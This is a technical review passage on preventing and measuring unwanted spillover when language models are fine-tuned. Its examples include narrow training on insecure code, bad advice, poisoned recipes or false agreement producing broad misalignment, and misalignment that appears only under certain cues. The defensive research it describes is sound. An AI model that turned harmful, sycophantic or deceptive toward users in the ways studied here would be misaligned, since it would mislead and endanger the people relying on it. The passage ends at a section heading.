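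Mixing in the good examples slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving these examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO balanced the two goals best. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the plots, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it out. Results varied little between runs.

The second task used a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights and greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposes a correct answer. Fierro and Roger used the same kind of data to test weight steering. Training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which were not in the training data. It also made the model more likely to confirm false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even when it answered direct questions about them correctly.

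The good examples here were corrections of false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty and the activation penalty did well, but gradient projection had the best combination of arithmetic and honesty. Its lead is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method. Safe LoRA again did poorly. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that its directions, taken from the difference between a chat model and its base model, capture refusal better than honesty about a user's mistakes. Gradient projection took its directions from the corrections themselves, so the gap between the two methods may come more from the choice of directions than from projection itself.

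The choice of good examples also mattered, since only corrections about common divisors stopped the model from confirming false answers to common-divisor questions. Azarbal and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simpler setting, where a model learned to assign colours to points according to an accompanying word. When they reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually corrected the answers for that word alone. With five words, accuracy began to improve in other categories too, but hardly at all for words about negative emotions.

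### Which text the penalty uses

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) judged the KL penalty less favorably in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with about 5,400 examples in each set. The table gives averages over the four datasets. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment.

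| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Adding an "evil" vector during training | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| "Evil" system prompt during training | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
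| 5% random safe data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected safe data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed most of the spillover but also almost half of the intended behaviour. The selected safe data removed slightly more spillover without reducing the intended behaviour, but the model gave many more incoherent answers than it did with the KL penalty. Each score comes from a single run.

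Azarbal and colleagues measured KL on separate examples of good behaviour, so the penalty left the medical answers free to change. Kaczér and colleagues measured it on the fine-tuning data, where the answers were supposed to change, so the penalty directly opposed the training loss. Using the fine-tuning data avoids having to choose protected inputs, but it makes the penalty's strength, λ, hard to set. On the medical data, λ = 0.03 left general misalignment at 10.3% and misalignment on medical questions at 52.5%. Raising λ to 0.3 removed the general misalignment but also cut the medical figure to 6.6%. The trade-off was easier for insecure code, where λ = 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and hardly changed the rate of insecure code.

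The same conflict appeared in a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues redefined arithmetic symbols, for instance by swapping plus and times, and asked the model to simplify expressions. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But the penalty did not hinder answering questions in Faroese, a language the original model could barely handle, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty may do the most harm when the new answers contradict ones the original model gives with confidence.

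The studies also disagree about mixing in safe data. Kaczér and colleagues cut general misalignment by almost nine-tenths with even a random selection of 270 examples (5 per cent of 5,400), close to the number that failed for Azarbal and colleagues. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a broad collection of ordinary requests. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from mixing when they used a more varied set, so variety probably explains part of the difference.

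For the selected version, Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did. They first trained misaligned models on the other three datasets, then scored each candidate answer by

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

with a small constant added to the denominator to stop very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 3 and 1 scores about 2. They also dropped refusals, which ranked highly but made the fine-tuned model less coherent. The method worked for insecure code even though the misaligned models had learned only from bad advice.

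### KL penalties against frozen layers

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, compared a KL penalty directly with restricting the weights. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs never mention it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal while it solved maths problems. They removed any solution that named the animal or got the answer wrong, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest.

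Across five models, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming that animal as a favourite by an average of 3.3 percentage points. A KL penalty that was strongest early in training cut the rise to 0.9 points. Maths accuracy still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty, although the penalty reduced the Llama model's gain by 7 points. Freezing layers only partly reduced the unwanted preference, and the model learned less maths as the researchers froze more layers.

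This result favours the penalty over plain layer freezing. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not test masks chosen by measurement, like those of Aguilar or of Pang and colleagues, so the result is weaker evidence about those. They also failed to produce subliminal misalignment reliably, so the comparison covers preferences and style but not harmful behaviour.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on maths solutions written in French. They wanted it to learn the maths but still answer English questions in English. They again measured the penalty on the training answers, and varied when it applied during the three epochs.

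| When the KL penalty applied | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then fading to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

With an early penalty, the model kept nearly all the maths and almost none of the French, so a penalty on the training data does not have to stop the model from learning the task if the developer lifts it in time. The French figures for the trained models are averages over the whole run, including two epochs before the late penalty began, so they may make that penalty look worse than it was. The late penalty's low maths score is better evidence against it.

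### Why training tends to find the broad solution

Ordinary training may not find a narrow solution even when one exists. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a KL penalty to train models that misbehaved only in the trained subject, then compared them with broadly misaligned ones. They measured efficiency, meaning how large a weight change the model needs to fit the training data, and stability, meaning how well a solution survives disturbance. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the results, the broad solution needed a smaller weight change and was more stable. With the narrow solution, a little more training without the penalty made the misalignment general again.

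The two-weight example has the same feature. The ordinary update (0.5, 0.5) has a length of about 0.71, while (0, 1), which leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, has a length of 1. A penalty on the size of the update therefore favours (0.5, 0.5), and a penalty on the output for (1, 0) favours (0, 1).

If a broadly misaligned solution fits the data with a smaller or simpler update than a narrow one, a tight limit on the update's size or complexity may rule out the narrow solution first. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 result on insecure code is consistent with this explanation, but other models show the opposite trend, so the explanation is incomplete.

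Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, and some schedules repeatedly raised the rate again to push the model out of its current solution. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned on other questions, and the largest difference of this kind shrank as they collected more answers. All the runs used LoRA and differed only in their schedule, so a mask or penalty might still have led to a different solution.

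### Removing a concept during training

A constraint on activations sits between a penalty on outputs and a restriction on weights. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), removes chosen directions from the activations throughout training:

h ← h − UUᵀh

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, and the columns of U are the unwanted directions. This is the same projection as before, applied to the model's internal signals instead of its gradients. While the projection removes a direction, moving the activations along it can't lower the loss, so training has to fit the examples some other way. The finished model runs without the projection.

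To find the directions, the researchers fine-tuned the model normally and compared its activations with the original's. They used principal component analysis to extract the main directions in which the activations differed. They then read the text that scored highest and lowest on each direction and kept the directions that seemed to represent crime, violence or secrecy. They also tried sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into more interpretable features.

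When the models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the version based on principal components cut misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-weight Mistral model. The models still wrote insecure code. Training on fewer examples left more misalignment at the same level of insecure coding, and removing random directions worked less well, so the method did more than slow the training down.

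The method also helped when every training example contained the same misleading pattern. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun on grammatical grounds, but the right answer always matched a gender stereotype about the person's job. In some of these tasks, accuracy on examples with the pattern reversed rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The method failed on one task that required distinguishing two similar grammar questions, because the researchers couldn't isolate separate directions for them. They accept that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better against emergent misalignment, and offer their method for cases where a developer has no such examples.

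### The same directions in activations and in weights

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* computed a subspace from the activations of a Qwen2.5-14B model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a careful speaker, and the subspace was derived from the differences in its activations. Removing this subspace from the activations during training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

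Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% in ordinary training. One likely reason, which also limits masks, is that training can still change a layer's input, and the layer's original weights can turn that change into movement along the protected direction.

The comparison isn't exact, because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the gradient experiment only two. More seriously, the activation projection also removed the bad advice the model was supposed to learn (its score fell from 0.902 to zero), while the gradient projection kept most of it (0.819). Giving reckless advice may depend on the same reckless persona that the activation projection removed. Writing insecure code is easier to separate from such a persona, which could be why kh4dien and colleagues preserved their trained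 task.

The choice of weight directions also matters. When the study instead blocked updates along directions taken from the weight changes of finished misaligned models, misaligned answers fell slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a harmful character on request.

### Penalising or shifting activations

A softer alternative to restricting weights is to penalise movement along a direction in the model's activations. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that became less safe after training on harmless reasoning problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 13.3% to 25.3%. They found a safety direction by comparing activations on refusals and on compliant answers to 520 harmful prompts, and added the squared movement along it to the loss.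 This restored safety without hurting reasoning scores in the two models that had shown the problem. But when they penalised only some layers, the movement could shift to others, and they then had to extend the penalty. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises chosen features only when they move in the harmful direction.

Kaczér and colleagues' activation penalty, LDIFS, covered all directions at every fifth layer and had almost no effect at any strength they tried. The trained behaviour didn't change either, so the penalty was probably too weak to test the idea properly. A similar penalty on separate good examples worked well in Azarbal and colleagues' second task.

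Preventive steering, the "evil" vector in the table above, adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so the examples put less pressure on the weights to produce the trait. It almost eliminated emergent misalignment, but it failed in reinforcement learning on maths problems. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, while training with the vector at the same strength lowered it to 38%. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, accuracy reached 88%.

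Subtracting the direction during training can increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-weight model away from the harmful persona during training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training adjusted the weights to compensate for the subtraction. They ran each version only once.

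### What the developer has to know first

The methods ask for different knowledge before training starts.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on separate text | Examples that bring out the behaviour to protect | Behaviour unlike those examples |
| KL penalty on the training data | Only the original model | Blocks some intended changes |
| Mixing in safe data | Good answers to varied requests | Situations that the answers don't cover |
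| Concept ablation | Directions that a person can recognise as unwanted | Other routes to the same behaviour |
| Gradient projection | Protected directions, or examples to compute them from | Directions that change or that the examples miss |
| Circuit mask | A way to score the behaviour, and prompts that trigger it | Other parts of the network that can produce it |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the unwanted data | Unwanted learning outside the removable weights |

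If a developer can collect varied examples of the behaviour to protect, a KL penalty on them is a sensible first choice. It did well in both of Azarbal and colleagues' tasks, and it doesn't require a theory about where in the network the behaviour comes from. Routing has an advantage when the developer can recognise some of the unwanted data but can't list everything it might affect. Concept ablation suits cases where the developer can't sort the data but an unwanted concept appears in the activations.

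Some studies have already combined weight restrictions with these methods. Most of the penalties here were applied to LoRA adapters, which also limit the rank of the weight changes. However, Kaczér and colleagues kept the rank at 32 throughout, so their results don't show whether a KL penalty would prevent the heavy spillover that Drake and Eberstadt saw at rank 1. Jin and colleagues combined removable experts, which restrict weights, with RMU, which acts on internal signals. Azarbal and colleagues suggest routing task data and alignment data to different weights, but they did not test this.

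## How to measure off-target behaviour

The methods described so far can look better or worse depending on what researchers test afterwards. For example, the damage to Qwen's maths barely showed up in its MMLU score. A careful evaluation starts before training, when the developer decides what should change and what else to test for unintended changes.

### Choosing the intended change and the test prompts

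The developer first writes down the intended behaviour, the inputs where it should appear and how often it should appear there. In the medical task that Azarbal and colleagues used, a harmful answer counted as success on a medical question and as spillover on any other. Some prompts are harder to classify. *ContextLift* (2026) studied models trained to give bad security, legal or medical advice, and tried to confine the bad advice to those subjects. Most of the misalignment that remained elsewhere was on prompts whose wording implied a request in the trained subject, so it's debatable whether it was spillover.

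The test prompts should vary in how similar they are to the training data. For a model trained on insecure code, a near set might contain other programming requests, such as explaining a function, while a far set would contain ordinary questions about marriage or money. Another set should be far in topic but similar in form, such as the same questions about marriage with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

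Distance from the training data predicts spillover. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) ran 822 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena through models before any harmful training and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. In all twelve settings, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. An average over a mixed set depends on how many of its prompts are close to the training data, so it's better to report each set separately.

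Spillover may depend more on the kind of task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but less evenly across kinds of task. When tutoring in other subjects, models trained on harmful tutoring were much more misaligned than models trained on harmful critiques. A test that changes both the subject and the task may miss this spillover.

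If a method learns from examples of good behaviour, as a KL penalty on separate text does, the test also needs to include situations that are missing from those examples.

The developer then runs every prompt through the original model, to see what fine-tuning changed, and through a model fine-tuned on the same data without restriction, to see how much spillover there was to prevent. Ye and colleagues counted a behaviour as a side effect only if at least three answers showed it and its rate was above the upper end of the original model's 95% confidence interval. It is also useful to compare against a model trained in the same way on harmless data, such as secure code, because some changes come from fine-tuning on any narrow dataset.

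### Rates, divergence and capability scores

A behaviour rate is the share of answers that a judge, usually another language model, labels as showing the behaviour. The rate depends on the threshold for the judge's score. Azarbal and colleagues used a threshold of 80 and Kaczér and colleagues used 30, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

The misalignment rate depends on which answers are counted. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are incoherent and 10 are coherent but harmful. The rate is 10% of all answers but 20% of coherent ones. A method that makes more answers incoherent can therefore raise the rate among coherent answers without changing the number of harmful ones, so researchers should report both rates.

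A prompt can reveal a behaviour only if it gives the model an opportunity to show it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore used several kinds of prompt and built a matrix of side effects. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which behaviour j changes as the researchers steer more strongly towards behaviour i. A similar matrix for fine-tuning would have one row per dataset, but filling it in would take a lot of work. Ye and colleagues, who produced 6,575 datasets, checked for behaviours other than the target only on a sample.

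KL divergence from the original model, averaged over off-target text, can detect changes that nobody thought to list, but it measures the size of a change, not its importance. Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Yes" 90% of the time and "Certainly" 10% of the time, and fine-tuning swaps the two. The divergence is about 1.76. If the probability of a harmful answer's first token instead rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.016, over 100 times smaller than for the harmless swap.

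KL divergence also favours methods that use it as a training penalty, at least on text similar to that used to compute the penalty. A comparison that includes such a method needs a separate measure of behaviour.

Capability scores, such as accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K, show whether the model has lost knowledge or skills. Researchers can also compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers without deciding in advance what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) did this for three fine-tuned models, alongside tests of instruction-following. The comparison showed that the fine-tuned models sometimes invented facts they couldn't have known and wandered off topic. The paper warns that such checks can't rule out subtler changes.

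### Specificity in model editing

Researchers who edit single facts in a model have measured spillover for years, under the name specificity or locality. A standard dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. After each edit, researchers prompt the model for neighbouring facts, such as the mother tongue of Montesquieu. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the model gives the true answer ("French") a higher probability than the inserted one ("English").

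In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found two gaps in this test. The test prompts don't include the edited fact, and the score compares only two possible answers. Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each test prompt, so the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English before it completes the sentence about Montesquieu. They also measured the KL divergence over all possible next tokens.

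The table gives neighbourhood scores for GPT-J. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers. The fine-tuning method changes one layer and limits how far each weight can move.

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also did worse on CounterFact+, so part of each drop comes from the extra sentence rather than the edit. MEMIT scored 0.01 below the unedited model on the original test and 0.23 below it on CounterFact+, while limited fine-tuning scored 0.04 and 0.09 below. Of the three methods, MEMIT was the most specific on the original test, but limited fine-tuning was the most specific on CounterFact+.

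*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) also found that when the edited subject appeared earlier in the text, edited models wrongly gave the inserted answer in over half of the tests.

Accuracy can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* by using MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into Llama 3 8B. They varied λ, the setting that controls how strongly MEMIT protects other knowledge, by a factor of 10,000. The last column of the table shows how often the model's most likely next token was the same as before the edit.

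| Protection (λ) | Exact answer correct | True answer preferred to inserted one | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 15,000 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

With the weakest protection, the top token changed on about a quarter of the unrelated prompts, but the two accuracy measures moved by only about two points. All the edited models scored slightly higher than the original on exact answers. One reason is that these tests use fixed reference answers that the original model may never have given. On ZsRE, another editing dataset, the original model's answer agreed with the reference only about a third of the time.

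The choice of measure also affects how methods compare. AlphaEdit, the null-space method, looked almost as specific as MEMIT on the preference test (87.2% against 87.7%), but its KL divergence was 0.63 against MEMIT's 0.43. This is further evidence that its approximate null space lets some of the edit leak. When Liu and colleagues ranked ten methods on two datasets, the accuracy-based rankings hardly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.28 and −0.09. The correlation was 0.75 for KL divergence and 0.97 for the top token.

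The test with λ is partly circular because λ limits how far a layer's outputs can move, so a measure of changed outputs will follow it more closely than a measure of correctness will. Both new measures also use only the first token after the question, so they would register a harmless change of opening word and could miss harmful content later in the answer. They work best when used alongside behaviour rates.

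### Comparing methods at equal on-target success

A method can reduce spillover simply by teaching the model less. The invented figures below show how this can mislead.

| Invented example | Intended behaviour | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, usual learning rate | 95% | 24% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, lower rate | 90% | 18% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, lowest rate | 70% | 7% |
| Mask A | 70% | 8% |
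| Mask B | 90% | 8% |

Mask A has no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, which teaches the model just as much of the intended behaviour with slightly less spillover. Mask A produces two-thirds less spillover than fine-tuning at the usual rate, but the model also learns less of the intended behaviour. Mask B does improve on ordinary fine-tuning. At 90% on-target success, it produces 8% spillover, compared with 18% for ordinary fine-tuning.

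This comparison uses a matched operating point, which means the developer has tuned each method to the same on-target success. The developer should tune the methods on one set of prompts, fix the settings and then measure spillover on another set. Otherwise the developer may pick settings that only happened to do well on the test prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues followed this order when they compared their circuit mask with an unmasked edit, although on-target success matched only approximately.

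Comparing methods at a single level of on-target success may not be enough, because one method can have less spillover than another at 70% success and more at 95%. A trade-off curve covers the whole range by plotting on-target success against spillover for each method at several strengths. One method is clearly better if it has less spillover at every level of success. Azarbal and colleagues drew such curves for most of their methods, but gradient projection had no obvious strength to vary and gave only a single point. Varying the learning rate or the number of training steps would be one way to get a curve for it.

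### Controls for masks and directions

Even when on-target success is matched, a mask might work only because of how many weights it leaves trainable, rather than which ones. Comparing it with a random mask that leaves the same number trainable in each layer tests this.

A model can learn a great deal even when the mask that limits which weights change is random. *SliceFine* (2025) updated a random 10% of each weight matrix in RoBERTa at a time and reached strong accuracy on language tasks, although it redrew the mask at intervals, so more than 10% of the weights could change overall. Good performance under a mask is therefore little evidence that the mask covers the right weights.

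*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) compared chosen and random subsets of weights in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It kept the fine-tuning changes in each subset and reset the other weights. On aircraft images, the chosen subset preserved 50.4% of the improvement in loss, compared with about 28% for each of ten random subsets with the same number of weights per layer. The choice clearly mattered, but the size of the changes also differed between subsets, which may explain part of the gap. *DV-Lens* (2026) controlled for size in a different experiment by replacing each chosen column of weights with a random one of similar length. Its interventions succeeded 30.8% of the time with the chosen columns and 3.1% with the random ones, though it drew only one random set per setting.

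Comparing adapters in a few layers with adapters in every layer requires a similar adjustment. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) held the number of layers times the rank constant. For instance, rank-32 adapters in 8 layers have about as many weights as rank-8 adapters in 32 layers.

Kasliwal and colleagues used an inverse mask as a control, letting only the weights with the lowest scores change. If an inverse mask works as well as the chosen mask, the scores carry no useful information, but an inverse mask is usually easier to outperform than a random one.

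For a projection or a steering vector, the equivalent control is a placebo direction, and its strength needs matching too. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared activation-steering vectors at fixed settings with three kinds of placebo: a random direction of the same length, a direction derived from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and a direction scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence. The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three placebos barely moved it. The third comparison is the most useful for spillover because it shows how much intended change each direction produces for the same disturbance elsewhere.

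A single placebo can be misleading. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in generated stories, and its placebo, a random direction, lowered the rate of the target type of event by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and by 7.8 at another. Testing several random directions would show how much their effects vary.

The developer should also repeat the whole training run with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, some models showed an unwanted persona in none of their answers, while others trained with the same data and settings showed it in 90%. With only one run per method, the developer could mistake such a difference for an effect of the mask.

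### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues also found that standard questions can miss most of the spillover, even with good controls. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary requests, with at least three training runs per mixture. They then asked each resulting model the eight questions from Betley and colleagues 100 times each, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

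When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. GPT-4.1 stayed below 2.1% on the standard test and reached 31.2% with the coding prompt. Even at 90% insecure code, both models gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding prompt. Both tests asked the same questions, which had nothing to do with programming, so the misalignment was broad but depended on the form of the answer.

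The averages also obscured a pattern on some questions, where misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share rose. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at three of the mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the high and low points did not overlap.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish and seafood recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a bored user mentioned a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was the same as the original model's, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem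 either. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave misaligned answers to some of the standard questions too.

Further training on good behaviour worked better than mixing. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. But both rates are based on few misaligned answers, about ten with the prompt and one without it if all 2,400 answers from the three runs counted.

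Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. One dataset contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the request used a format from the training data. Most models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so. Repeating that instruction in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many answers.

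The effect was weaker when the model had written the training answers itself, and when the answers included reasoning. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time under the training instruction if it had written the answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 3.1% of the time after training on answers with their reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

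ContextLift found the same pattern with bad advice. Adding general safety data reduced misalignment on ordinary questions from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. A single sentence hinting at the trained subject raised it again to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for legal advice and 58.2% for medicine.

Dubiński and colleagues tested data mixing, later training on good behaviour and changes to the training prompts. They did not test restrictions on weights, such as masks, projections or gradient routing, so applying their result to those methods is an inference. The inference is reasonable for masks and projections, because the model could still learn a response to the cue through the unrestricted weights or directions. With gradient routing, deleting the removable weights might also delete the conditional behaviour, if those weights had learned it. Finding out in either case would require a test that includes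 cues.

Such a test is easiest to build when the developer knows which training data might be harmful and can copy its format, topic and typical phrases. The developer should also test the original model with the same cues, since some prompts might provoke bad answers from any model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to find less obvious cues. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt, so a developer could rank many candidate prompts by this similarity and test the closest first.

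### What a count of zero means

Eight questions with 100 answers each give 800 answers. If none is misaligned, the true rate may still be above zero. When a model fails independently with probability p on each answer, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 800 this is 0.37%, or about 3,700 misaligned answers per million. The usual error bar, based on a normal distribution, has zero width when there are no failures, which wrongly suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

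The limit of 0.37% assumes that the answers are independent, but 100 answers to the same question tend to be alike. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never fails on a given question, the 800 answers contain only eight independent observations, and a model that fails on 31% of all such questions would still have a 5% chance of passing. Real models fall between these extremes. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that allow for repeated answers can be more than three times the usual ones. A standard error three times as large corresponds to a sample one-ninth the size, or about 89 answers here, which raises the limit to 3.3%. Adding new questions would therefore help more than collecting extra answers to the same eight.

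The same arithmetic applies to training runs. If three runs all produce clean models, the method could still fail in up to 63% of runs.

Small samples are even less useful for showing that a method has reduced a rare behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how strongly finding no instances of a behaviour favours one rate over another. With 520 prompts, that result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 4,600 prompts to make the result even ten times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

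Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) propose a more efficient approach in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. One of their models had learned to compare secret passwords safely, but 2,000 samples usually contained no failures either before or after this training. They needed a few hundred thousand samples to confirm that training had made failures rarer. ALE instead takes the difference between the log-probabilities that the models before and after training give each token, and exaggerates it in the direction that undoes the training until failures become common. It measures the failure rate at that point and how quickly the rate changes with the amount of exaggeration, then extrapolates back to the real models. With about 1,000 labelled answers, ALE could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three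 of direct measurements.

ALE requires the full token probabilities of both models, which rules out many commercial ones. It is designed for failures that fine-tuning makes rarer. Spillover usually makes a behaviour more common, so a developer would presumably have to exaggerate the effect of training instead of undoing it. ALE also estimates how often one specified failure occurs on given prompts. If the standard questions don't contain the cue, even a precise estimate of the failure rate on them doesn't measure the rate when a user asks for a Python string.

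## How longer or later training changes the result

Most experiments so far tested a model straight after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Developers may train for longer, or fine-tune the model again for another purpose, and either can bring back behaviour that a restriction had suppressed. This can happen even while the restriction holds, because training can produce the same behaviour through parts of the model that the restriction doesn't cover.

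### Blocking the features behind misalignment

*BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, studies this in detail for a restriction on activations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad financial advice, and wanted the model to learn the advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 of 32 into more than 60,000 features, and looked for the few that control misalignment.

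They first fine-tuned a copy of the model without any restriction until it was misaligned, then listed the features whose average activation had risen or fallen most. A feature can change without causing misalignment, so they also tested each one by steering with it. They kept the features that made the original model misaligned when pushed one way and repaired the misaligned copy when pushed the other. They then ranked these by how far each could change behaviour without making too many answers incoherent, and chose the top 20.

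They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current activation and z₀ is its activation in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 1, an activation of 1.5 costs 0.25 and an activation of 0.5 costs nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. A coefficient λ sets the strength of the total penalty.

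After one pass through the financial data with ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of answers to separate test prompts were misaligned. The penalty cut this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. The same 20 features also worked for other training data, such as bad health advice and insecure code. Across six domains, the strongest penalties reduced misalignment by up to 95%. At λ = 13,000, the average reduction was 93%, the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%.

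Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and choosing features only by how much they had changed gave a partial reduction, so the steering tests were worth the effort. The method also gave a better trade-off than the KL penalty from Kaczér and colleagues, which is computed on the training data. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare their method with a KL penalty computed on separate examples of good behaviour, which had worked well for Azarbal and colleagues.

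### How the misalignment came back

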